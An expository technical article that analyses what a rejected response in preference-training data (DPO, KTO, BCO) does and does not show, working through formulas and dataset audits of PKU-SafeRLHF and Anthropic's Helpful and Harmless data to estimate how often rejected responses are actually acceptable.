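# Rejected responses as negative examples: what a lost comparison does and does not show

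## Preference pairs and how training uses the rejected response

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. Developers collect comparisons between responses and adjust the model toward the ones that won. The basic unit of this data is the preference pair, a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training uses both responses, and most methods treat the rejected one as a negative example, a response whose probability they try to lower.

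A rejection records only that a response lost one comparison, not why it lost. Both responses may have been good, both may have been bad, or the annotator may have made a mistake.

### How a pair comes about

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure for collecting preference pairs. A developer gives a model a prompt, samples two answers and shows both to a human labeler, who picks the better one. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which the paper uses in its experiments, has 170,000 dialogues. Each ends with two responses from a language model and a label marking the one the human preferred.

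The details of this pattern vary. The two responses may come from one model under different sampling settings or from two different models, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes. According to *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a pair useful for training, the labels typically come from language-model judges or from reward models, which are models trained on comparisons to score responses. Some dataset builders don't judge each pair and always mark the stronger model's response as chosen. Others pair an expert's response with a model's, which may be adequate even if it loses. The dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 5,386 pairs over 2,243 prompts, and in 91% of the pairs an expert wrote the accepted response.

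When a developer samples more than two responses to a prompt, any two of them can form a pair. In an experiment on movie reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 opening phrases and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per phrase. If there are no ties, the second-best of four responses wins two comparisons and loses one, so it appears in the data twice as chosen and once as rejected.

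### Better and good enough

A comparison gives a relative judgment that one response is better than another. Judging whether a response is good enough is absolute and requires a standard from outside the pair, such as correctness or harmlessness. A response is acceptable if it meets the stated standard for its prompt, whether or not it won a comparison, and unaligned if it fails that standard. A pair can therefore contain two acceptable responses, two unaligned responses, or one of each.

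- In a both-good pair, both responses are acceptable. Someone asks for the capital of Australia. One response is "Canberra"; the other is "Canberra" with a sentence of history. The annotator likes the history, and a correct answer enters the data as rejected.
- In a mixed pair, exactly one response is acceptable. Someone asks whether bleach and ammonia make a good bathroom cleaner. One response warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and the other recommends it.
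- In a both-bad pair, neither response is acceptable. Someone asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. One response gives 406 and the other 48. The annotator picks the closer number, and a wrong answer enters the data as chosen.

A pair's type depends on the standard as well as the responses. If the standard is harmlessness instead of correctness, the two wrong products form a both-good pair. The recorded label is the same in every case, with one response chosen and the other rejected.

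### From a comparison to a training loss

Most methods turn comparisons into a training signal through the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. The model assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the gap between two rewards sets the odds of the comparison:

Pr(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

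Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded outcomes most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

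In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the language model to earn high rewards. A penalty of strength β keeps it close to the reference model, the frozen model from which training started. DPO (direct preference optimization), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges these two steps. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the trained model gives a response and p_ref(y | x) for the probability under the reference model. The best possible model p* under the penalized objective has a known form:

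p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the language model itself, with y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser:

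L_DPO = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), where r̂(x, y) = β log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))

The difference inside σ is the margin, which measures how much more likely the trained model makes the chosen response relative to the rejected one than the reference model does, scaled by β. Before training starts, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3, the margin with β = 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments, is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474.

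The gradient of the loss shows what happens to each response:

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log p(y_w | x) − ∇log p(y_l | x))

Training moves the model's parameters against this gradient, so the term ∇log p(y_w | x) raises the probability of the chosen response and −∇log p(y_l | x) lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front weights both terms equally. It is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 in the worked example, and it shrinks as the margin grows. It does not depend on whether the rejected response was acceptable, so at the first step the short "Canberra" and the recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia get the same weight.

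The loss also depends only on the margin, and different changes in the two responses' probabilities can produce the same margin. If the chosen response falls by 1 and the rejected response by 6, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss again 0.474, even though both responses have become less probable. When the probability of chosen responses falls while the margin grows, this is called likelihood displacement.

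### Why comparisons do not fix a line between acceptable and unacceptable

Take any set of rewards and add to each an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The gap between two responses to that prompt does not change:

(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + f(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Every comparison probability stays the same too. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for rankings of any length and call it a well-known underspecification problem.

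A comparison does not show whether the rejected response is acceptable. Suppose, for example, that a response is acceptable if its reward is above 0, and that two responses to a prompt have rewards of 3 and 1. Both are acceptable, and the better one wins 88% of the time. Subtracting 2 from each reward gives 1 and −1, so only the better response is acceptable. Subtracting 4 gives −1 and −3, so neither is. The better response still wins 88% of the time in both cases. More annotators or more comparisons would measure that rate more precisely, but they could not show which of the three pairs produced it. Because the shift f(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, finding the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses for one prompt would not settle it for the next.

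Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assumed rewards and reach the same limit. Comparison data determine the probability that one response beats another, but determine the scores behind those probabilities only up to a constant shift. If winners and losers come independently from two separate pools, a suitable score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A score of zero then means that the response is equally common in both pools. Because the score depends on the pools, many responses in a dataset full of good ones would score below zero.

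Developers can fix the constant by convention. Some normalize rewards so that the average for each prompt is zero, but then some responses score below zero even when every response to the prompt is acceptable. DPO also fixes the constant, so that r̂ = 0 means the trained model gives the response the same probability as the reference model did. This zero marks no change since the start of training rather than the border of acceptability.

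The missing line does not affect which model is best. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by f(x) lead to the same best model p*. Under the formula for p*, a response gains probability whenever its reward exceeds β log Z(x), a kind of average reward over the reference model's responses. A good response that lost narrowly to a better one can therefore also gain probability. But this result depends on the true comparison probabilities, and a dataset such as Anthropic's has only one label per pair. For a pair that occurs once, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum. Training therefore treats a rejected response that 45% of annotators would have preferred the same way as one that 1% would have preferred, unless other pairs in the data offset this.

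### Where "rejected" becomes "undesirable"

DPO trains on the difference between the two responses, so the push on the rejected response weakens once the chosen one has pulled ahead. Other methods treat each response separately. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) observe that the field often treats a chosen response as "desirable" when the data show only that it beat the alternative. They propose a reward model with an acceptability threshold to address this. Treating every rejected response as undesirable relies on the same unsupported inference.

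Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took that step openly. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists) trains on single responses with a label of desirable or undesirable. Let s = log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)), the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. The losses are:

desirable: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(s − z₀)))

undesirable: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − s)))

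The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each class counts. The reference point z₀ measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model overall. In practice, all the prompts in a small batch share one estimate of z₀. To lower the loss on an undesirable response, training has to push s below z₀, and the formula does not include the response that was preferred over it.

Most public datasets consisted of pairs, so Ethayarajh and colleagues split n pairs into 2n single examples, labeling every winner desirable and every loser undesirable. They call this a "naive assumption" made for simplicity and expect a more careful conversion to do better. One of their theorems, which connects the assumption to the shift argument, shows that adding a prompt-dependent amount to the rewards leaves the comparison probabilities and the best model unchanged but, with a fixed reference point, changes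 the values that KTO works with. The pairs alone therefore do not determine those values.

The naive conversion nonetheless worked well on their benchmarks, where KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples, which left most rejected responses without a partner. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) found a weaker result on Anthropic's dataset, where KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did. Neither set of results isolates what happened to acceptable responses that had lost.

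KTO's gradient vanishes for responses whose s is extreme in either direction, so training may pass over some mislabeled examples. But the push is strongest at the start of training, when s and z₀ are both 0 for every example, so an acceptable response labeled undesirable gets the full push from the first step.

Jung and colleagues proposed a related method, BCO (binary classifier optimization). It trains a classifier that maps chosen responses to 1 and rejected responses to 0, with the implicit reward r̂ as its score. For a chosen and a rejected response to prompts of equal weight, the loss is:

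L_BCO = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − δ) − log σ(−(r̂(x, y_l) − δ))

The justification for BCO does not require rejected responses to be bad. The BCO loss is provably always larger than the DPO loss on the same pairs, so lowering it also limits how large the DPO loss can be. The shift δ, which tightens this bound, is set midway between the average rewards of chosen and rejected responses. In the worked example, the chosen response has a reward of 0.2 and the rejected one has a reward of −0.3, so δ is −0.05. The BCO loss is then about 1.152, compared with 0.474 for DPO.

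The dividing line δ lies between winners and losers, regardless of where the standard of acceptability is. Even if every response in a dataset were acceptable, training would still push the losers below δ. Jung and colleagues also tested BCO on single responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset with helpfulness scores. They counted a score of 5 as a thumbs-up and everything lower as a thumbs-down, so a response with a score of 4 became a negative example.

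*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the KTO loss to diffusion language models. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) derives a reward threshold from a small set of pairs and uses it to label a much larger set of single responses that were never compared. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that such methods generally assume clean labels, with negatives that are objectively worse. This assumption fails in their own setting, where other users' writing serves as the negative examples for one user, and training also penalizes the general skill that all the users share.

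### Training on rejected responses alone

Some researchers drop the chosen responses altogether. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, did so because they found chosen responses too unreliable. In Anthropic's dataset the chosen responses were only marginally less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. Without its chosen term, the DPO loss becomes:

log(1 + (p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x))^β)

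This quantity approaches its minimum only as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero. Duan and colleagues warn that minimizing it leads to "catastrophic unlearning", in which the model becomes useless. Rafailov and colleagues had seen similar damage even when training also used chosen responses. When they raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting factor, the model answered requests for a summary by repeating the word "when".

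To prevent this, Duan and colleagues contrast each rejected response with several that the model generated itself. They report less harmful output than earlier methods produced, with comparable quality. But their reason for distrusting chosen responses also applies to rejected ones. If the two groups barely differ in harmfulness, some rejected responses are about as harmless as the ones chosen over them.

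In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 500,000 prompts with four responses each. A reward model ranked the four responses. The top two counted as preferred and the bottom two as dis-preferred, so two responses became negative examples even when all four were good. One version of the method used only the dis-preferred responses and still learned, provided that a strong penalty kept the model near the reference model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe the aim as removing the dis-preferred responses from the reference model's output while retaining the preferred ones, so the responses to be removed include any acceptable ones ranked in the bottom two.

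All these methods work as intended when the rejected response really is unaligned. When is a rejected response not unaligned, and what does a model lose when training makes an acceptable response less likely?

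## How many rejected responses should be acceptable, by calculation

How many rejected responses are acceptable depends mainly on how good the model that wrote them was. The acceptable share, π, is the probability that a response sampled for a prompt meets the stated standard. When π is high, many pairs contain two acceptable responses, and one of them must be rejected.

### Two responses and a perfect judge

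Suppose a model writes two responses to a prompt independently, and each is acceptable with probability π. The judge always prefers an acceptable response to an unaligned one. When both responses are acceptable or both are unaligned, the judge picks a winner on other grounds, such as style. The three types of pair then have these probabilities:

- both-good pair: π²
- mixed pair: 2π(1 − π), because either the first or the second response can be the acceptable one
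- both-bad pair: (1 − π)²

The rejected response is acceptable only in a both-good pair, and the chosen response is unaligned only in a both-bad pair. So:

Pr(rejected response is acceptable) = π²

Pr(chosen response is acceptable) = 1 − (1 − π)²

At π = 0.7, 100 pairs contain, on average, 49 both-good pairs, 42 mixed pairs and 9 both-bad pairs. So 49% of rejected responses and 91% of chosen ones are acceptable. These two shares always average π, here 70%, because judging sorts responses into chosen and rejected without changing them.

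Except where a source is named, the formulas in this section are elementary derivations and not published results.

### A published model that gives 62%

The closest published calculation comes from a branch of machine learning called pairwise comparison classification. The task is to separate two classes, positive and negative, using only pairs in which one item is known to be more likely positive than the other. Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, worked out what such pairs contain. With "acceptable" as the positive class, their first two theorems give:

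Pr(winner is acceptable) = π / (π + (1 − π)²)

Pr(loser is acceptable) = π² / (π² + (1 − π))

At π = 0.7 these are 89% and 62%, compared with 91% and 49% in the calculation above. The whole difference comes from the mixed pairs.

Feng and colleagues start with two items in a fixed order and a labeler who knows the true class of each. The labeler accepts the pair as a comparison if the classes are positive–positive, positive–negative or negative–negative. A negative–positive pair contradicts the order, but they note that the labeler could swap the two items and keep it. If the labeler always did so, mixed pairs would have probability 2π(1 − π), and the shares would be 91% and 49%. However, the proof of their first theorem covers only the three accepted orders, which excludes half of the mixed pairs.

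At π = 0.7, that leaves 79 of every 100 pairs, of which 49 are both-good, 21 mixed and 9 both-bad. The loser is acceptable in 49 of the 79 (62%) and the winner in 70 (89%). These shares average 75%, although only 70% of the model's responses are acceptable. The average rose because each missing pair had one acceptable and one unaligned response, an acceptable rate of only 50%.

Later papers differ in which count they use. *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) restates the model with mixed pairs counted once. *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) orders every independent pair and discards none, so pairs with different classes have probability 2π(1 − π).

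The double count fits preference data better, because a judge who compares two responses picks a winner, and the pair stays in the dataset whichever response wins. The single count would fit if a developer decided in advance which response should win and discarded the pairs in which a check showed the reverse. Feng and colleagues' experiments cannot settle which count describes real comparisons, because the researchers generated single examples with the error rates their own formulas predict. The corrected training method they build on these formulas also assumes the single count.

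Discarding pairs has one advantage, which is that it reveals something about π. The fraction of pairs kept is 1 − π(1 − π), so Feng and colleagues can recover π from it:

π = 1/2 ± √(fraction kept − 3/4)

A kept fraction of 0.79 means that π is either 0.7 or 0.3, and a developer who knows which class is larger can choose between them. Developers can't calculate π this way for a preference dataset that keeps every pair, so they have to measure it by checking a sample of responses against the standard.

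### Judges who make mistakes

Real judges sometimes prefer the unaligned response in a mixed pair. If they do so with probability ε, the flip rate, some acceptable responses from mixed pairs join the rejected ones:

Pr(rejected response is acceptable) = π² + 2π(1 − π)ε

With π = 0.7, raising ε from 0 to 0.2 increases the share of rejected responses that are acceptable from 49% to 57%, and reduces the share of chosen responses that are acceptable from 91% to 83%. Only mistakes in mixed pairs change these shares. If both responses are acceptable, the rejected one is acceptable whichever the judge picks. A judge who tosses a coin has ε = 0.5, so 70% of both chosen and rejected responses are acceptable, the same as before judging.

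The flip rate can even exceed one half if the judge ranks responses by a different standard from the one that defines "acceptable". *Helpful or Safe?* tested this on UltraFeedback by rescoring 500 random pairs with three other scorers. Two general-purpose reward models scored the recorded winner higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained to rate safety did so in only 45.2%, which is below chance (p = 0.033).

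That figure covers all pairs, including those in which both responses were harmless, so it is not a flip rate. It still shows that a perfect judge is a poor assumption when the standard is harmlessness and the judge scored mainly for helpfulness. If ε were 0.55 at π = 0.7, 72% of rejected responses would be harmless, compared with 68% of chosen ones, so training would make the slightly safer group less likely.

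### Easy and hard prompts

The calculation so far uses the same π for every prompt, but models find some prompts much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the way success grows with repeated attempts to how single-attempt success rates vary across problems, especially to the problems with rates near zero.

This spread raises the rejected share. The share is now the average of π² over prompts, and the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance:

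average of π² = (average of π)² + variance of π

Suppose π is 0.95 for half of the prompts and 0.45 for the other half. The average is still 0.7, but the variance is 0.0625, so 55% of rejected responses are acceptable instead of 49%. The share is 90% on the easy prompts and 20% on the hard ones. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds on 70% of prompts and always fails on the rest. There are then no mixed pairs, and 70% of rejected responses are acceptable.

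Judge errors add to this effect. In the example with easy and hard prompts, a flip rate of 0.2 raises the share of rejected responses that are acceptable from 55% to 61%.

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can calculate the share without collecting any preferences. They often measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates it by fitting a distribution to the success rates p of individual problems and averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution. For k = 2, this is the formula for the chosen response under a perfect judge. Since the chosen and rejected shares add up to twice the average π:

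Pr(rejected response is acceptable) = 2 × pass@1 − pass@2

A model that solves 70% of problems on the first attempt and 85% within two attempts would therefore have correct answers in 55% of its rejected responses. The formula already accounts for differences between problems.

### Four candidates instead of two

Many developers sample more than two responses and then select a pair. With four independent responses and a perfect judge, the best one is acceptable unless all four are unaligned, which at π = 0.7 happens less than 1% of the time. The share of rejected responses that are acceptable depends on which of the other three the developer pairs with the best one.

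If the developer takes the worst of the four, it is acceptable only when all four are:

Pr(worst of four is acceptable) = π⁴

At π = 0.7 this is 24%. With five candidates it is π⁵, or 17%.

If the developer instead takes one of the three non-winners at random, the share is much higher. Four responses contain 4π acceptable ones on average. Subtracting the winner's share and dividing by three gives:

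Pr(random non-winner is acceptable) = (4π − 1 + (1 − π)⁴) / 3

At π = 0.7 this is 60%, compared with 49% for a plain pair. Picking the best of four almost always removes an acceptable response, but the random draw does little to select an unaligned one.

A widely used version of UltraFeedback follows the second rule. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues built it to train the chat model described in *Zephyr* (2023). The original dataset has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses that GPT-4 scored. They marked the response with the highest average score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They picked at random, rather than always using the lowest-scored response, to "encourage diversity and make the DPO objective more challenging". The dataset is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes 61,100 training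 pairs built this way.

The four UltraFeedback responses come from different models, so they do not share one π, but this hardly changes the 60%. If the four models have acceptable shares of 0.95, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.4, which also average 0.7, a random non-winner is still acceptable 60% of the time. The worst of the four is acceptable 20% of the time instead of 24%, because the weakest model is more likely to produce an unacceptable response.

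Other selection rules give intermediate values. If a developer ranks four responses from one model and uses all six pairs, as Rafailov and colleagues did with their movie reviews, the share of rejected responses that are acceptable is again π², or 49%. If the developer uses the bottom two of four as negative examples, as in the experiment by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, the share is 45%.

The following table gives the acceptable share for several values of π. It assumes that every response has the same π and that the judge is perfect, except in the column with ε = 0.2, where the judge is imperfect. The column that counts mixed pairs once uses the formula from Feng's group, and the rest are elementary derivations.

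| π | Chosen, of two | Rejected, of two | Rejected, of two, ε = 0.2 | Rejected, mixed pairs counted once | Rejected, worst of four | Rejected, random non-winner of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 1% | 5% | 1% | <1% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 9% | 17% | 11% | 1% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 35% | 33% | 6% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 49% | 57% | 62% | 24% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 81% | 85% | 89% | 66% | 87% |
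| 0.95 | >99% | 90% | 92% | 95% | 81% | 93% |

Rejecting the worst response from a larger set makes the negative example more likely to be unaligned, but it does not always produce a better model. The common practice is to choose the response with the highest reward and reject the one with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that, with many samples per prompt, training worked better when the rejected response was about two standard deviations below the average reward than when it had the lowest reward. If rewards follow a bell curve, about 98% of responses score higher than that point. So if the reward model ranks responses by the same standard that defines "acceptable", a response there is acceptable only if π is above about 98%.

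### A single standard and independent samples

All these formulas treat a response as either acceptable or unaligned, although quality usually comes in degrees. The probability that a rejected response is acceptable is still π² if the judge ranks responses on a continuous scale and "acceptable" means above some cutoff. The rejected response is then the lower of two draws, so it is above the cutoff only if both are. Here π is the share of responses above the cutoff.

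The choice of cutoff matters much more. If 70% of responses meet a lenient standard and 30% meet a strict one, then 49% of rejected responses are acceptable by the lenient standard and 9% by the strict one, even though the dataset and labels are the same. Feng and colleagues consider this an advantage of comparisons because labelers with different standards can still agree on which item is more likely positive. But a figure such as 49% is hard to interpret unless the standard is also stated.

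A single scale is a stronger assumption than a sharp cutoff. A response can be more helpful but less safe than its rival, so the judge's order may differ from the order by the stated standard. The formulas count such cases as flips in mixed pairs. Tate and colleagues allow for a related kind of error. They order each pair by how likely the items are to be positive, so the item placed first can still turn out to be negative.

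The other main assumption is that the two responses are independent. Separate samples from one model are independent once the prompt is fixed, and the variance of π accounts for differences between prompts. Independence can fail when one response is an edited version of the other, because both may contain the same mistake, or when a developer deliberately selects responses that differ. With a perfect judge, the share of rejected responses that are acceptable always equals the share of pairs in which both responses are acceptable. Shared mistakes raise this share because they make the two responses succeed or fail together, while selecting for difference can lower it.

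The share of rejected responses that are acceptable is at least 2π − 1, however the judge decides and however the two responses depend on each other. This is because each pair contains 2π acceptable responses on average, and at most one of them can be the chosen response. The minimum is 40% at π = 0.7 and 80% at π = 0.9, where it is only one percentage point below the figure for independent samples. For a strong model, then, the assumptions about the judge and about independence make little difference, as long as π is right.

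### Better models and weaker evidence

The better the model that writes the responses, the less a rejection reveals about whether a response is unaligned. This follows from comparing how often the two kinds of response lose. With two independent responses and a perfect judge, an acceptable response can lose only to another acceptable one. If it loses half of those comparisons, its overall chance of losing is π/2. An unaligned response always loses to an acceptable one and loses half the time to another unaligned one, so its chance of losing is (1 + π)/2. Dividing the second chance by the first gives:

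(1 + π) / π = 1 + 1/π

At π = 0.1, an unaligned response is 11 times as likely to lose as an acceptable one. At π = 0.5 it is 3 times as likely, and at π = 0.95 only about twice as likely. A strong model also writes few unaligned responses. At π = 0.95, 5% of all responses and just under 10% of rejected responses are unaligned, so treating every rejected response as a failure would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

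*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open language model of the same name, describes a problem of this kind. The developers tried to modernize the UltraFeedback procedure with a newer judge and more capable models to write the responses. Training on the new pairs gave an average score of 55.4 on nine benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 from their older preference data. They write that the likely reason is that the response-writing models were "universally too good", which left little meaningful contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

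They then made the rejected responses worse on purpose. Always including some responses from weaker models raised the average to 56.3, and also using the lowest-scored response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

A calculation with invented values shows how much such changes could matter. Suppose four strong models each write acceptable responses 95% of the time. A random non-winner is then acceptable 93% of the time. Replacing one of the four with a weak model that succeeds 40% of the time lowers that figure to 75%. Also taking the worst response, instead of a random non-winner, lowers it to 34%.

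The developers measured benchmark scores and did not count acceptable responses, so their results are consistent with this calculation but do not confirm it. A larger quality gap might help training even when both responses are acceptable.

They also built pairs without a judge, always marking a response from a 32-billion-parameter model as chosen and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected. These pairs alone gave an average of 57.6, and combining them with the judged pairs gave 60.4. Under this rule, the acceptable share of rejected responses is the small model's own π. This share can be low on hard mathematics but high on simple questions, where the small model's correct answers become negative examples along with its mistakes.

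## How often both responses are good or both are bad in real datasets

To sort real pairs into both-good, mixed and both-bad, someone has to judge each response on its own as well as record which one won. Few preference datasets contain both kinds of label. PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails mark each response as safe or unsafe. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer have numerical ratings, which become good or bad labels once someone chooses a cutoff. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset has only comparisons, so researchers have judged its responses individually afterwards.

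### PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) built the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset from prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Language models wrote more than three-quarters of the 44,600 prompts, following guidelines for 19 categories of harm. Small models from the Alpaca family answered each prompt once at default settings and ten more times at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. The researchers kept well-formed responses that differed from each other. More than 28 annotators, working with an AI system, labeled 265,000 responses as safe or unsafe. They also compared responses to the same prompt, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which gave 166,800 preference pairs.

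*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF as safe or unsafe, under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. It classified 82.2% of chosen responses as unsafe and 2.1% of rejected responses as safe. In 16.0% of pairs, the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. These figures are enough to work out the share of every other pair type.

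The chosen response was safe in 17.8% of pairs. In 16.0% of pairs, a safe chosen response was set against an unsafe rejected one, so the other 1.8% are both-good pairs. The remaining safe rejected responses, in 0.3% of pairs, lost to unsafe ones, leaving 81.9% as both-bad pairs.

About 10% of all responses, chosen and rejected together, are safe (π ≈ 10%). If responses were independent and the judge were perfect, both responses would be good in 1% of pairs, only one in 18%, and neither in 81%. The measured shares are close to these, at 2%, 16% and 82%.

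By Kumar and colleagues' counts, neither response was safe in most of this dataset's pairs. When exactly one was safe, it won about 98% of the time. They write that the safety labels are "effectively inverted", but these counts suggest that the problem is a shortage of safe responses.

The 82% may not hold for PKU-SafeRLHF as a whole. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) used a release with 82,100 pairs for training, about twice as many as were audited. An earlier release had over 300,000 pairs, and according to *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the release's own labels mark 51,166 of them as having one safe and one unsafe response. At most 17% of the pairs were therefore mixed, which agrees with the audit, but this does not show how many of the rest had two safe responses and how many had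 two unsafe ones.

A test that Ji and colleagues ran on moderation tools suggests a far more even division. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5% of the unsafe responses and 0.2% of the safe ones, and it was right 53% of the time overall. If u is the unsafe share of the test responses, then:

0.05u + 0.998(1 − u) = 0.53

This gives u ≈ 0.49, and the results for another tool, Google's Perspective API, give 0.50. The acceptable share equals the share of both-good pairs plus half the share of mixed pairs. So if the whole dataset had π = 0.5 and at most 17% mixed pairs, both-good and both-bad pairs would each make up at least 41%. This estimate is rough because it combines two releases, and the researchers may have balanced their test data on purpose. Still, its both-good share is far above the audit's 2%.

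Part of such a gap can come from the standard used to judge safety. The dataset's annotators could mark a response to a harmful prompt as safe if it avoided enabling harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares these labels with those from a stricter rubric based on hazard categories from the industry consortium MLCommons. Most of the labels that changed were for borderline responses that gave harm-relevant facts in a neutral tone, which counts as enabling harm under the stricter rubric. The annotators also graded the harm in unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe, so a developer who tolerated minor harm would find more acceptable responses in the same data.

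Prompts with more responses also weigh more heavily in any count of pair types, because they contribute more pairs. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a related project, each prompt received three to six responses and crowdworkers compared all the possible pairs. A prompt with six responses therefore contributes 15 pairs, compared with 3 for a prompt with three responses.

### Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data

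*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic made this dataset by merging two collections. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses, considering quality, comprehensiveness and factual accuracy. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful of the two, ignoring everything else. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm, and their prompts ranged from violent crime to a question about what the model would write with alphabet soup.

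Kumar and colleagues also ran their audit on the single-turn conversations in this dataset (49,388 pairs), and the result was almost the reverse of their PKU-SafeRLHF result. Only 6.6% of chosen responses were unsafe, 87.2% of rejected responses were safe, and 8.0% of pairs had a safe winner and an unsafe loser. By the same subtraction, both responses were good in 85% of pairs, one was good and one bad in 10%, and both were bad in 5%.

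| Dataset | Both-good | Mixed | Both-bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 43,452 pairs, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 16% | 82% |
| Calculated for π = 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Helpful and Harmless, 49,388 single-turn pairs, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Calculated for π = 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The fit is worse for Anthropic's data, which has more both-good and both-bad pairs and fewer mixed ones than predicted, as differences between prompts would produce. The flip rate for mixed pairs is also higher, at about 19%. Kumar and colleagues explain that "rejected" in this dataset means less helpful, not less safe. That matches the instructions for the helpful part of the data, but crowdworkers compared harm in the harmless part.

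Two of the researchers checked the judge, GPT-4o-mini, by labeling 200 other responses by hand without seeing its labels. It agreed with them on 93%. Nearly all its errors were unsafe responses it had called safe, which made up 13 of the 100 responses it had called safe. Correcting for the same error rate in Anthropic's data would lower the safe share of rejected responses from 87% to about 76%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the 200 responses answered prompts from safety benchmarks, where harmful answers are more common.

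The harmless part is much worse. Chehbouni and colleagues hand-labeled a random 10% of its 42,000 chosen conversations. They found 43.7% of these 4,200 to be harmful, with explicit answers to the provocation or harmful opinions about minority groups, and concluded that these had won only because the alternative was worse. If so, both responses are bad in at least about 44% of the pairs in this part.

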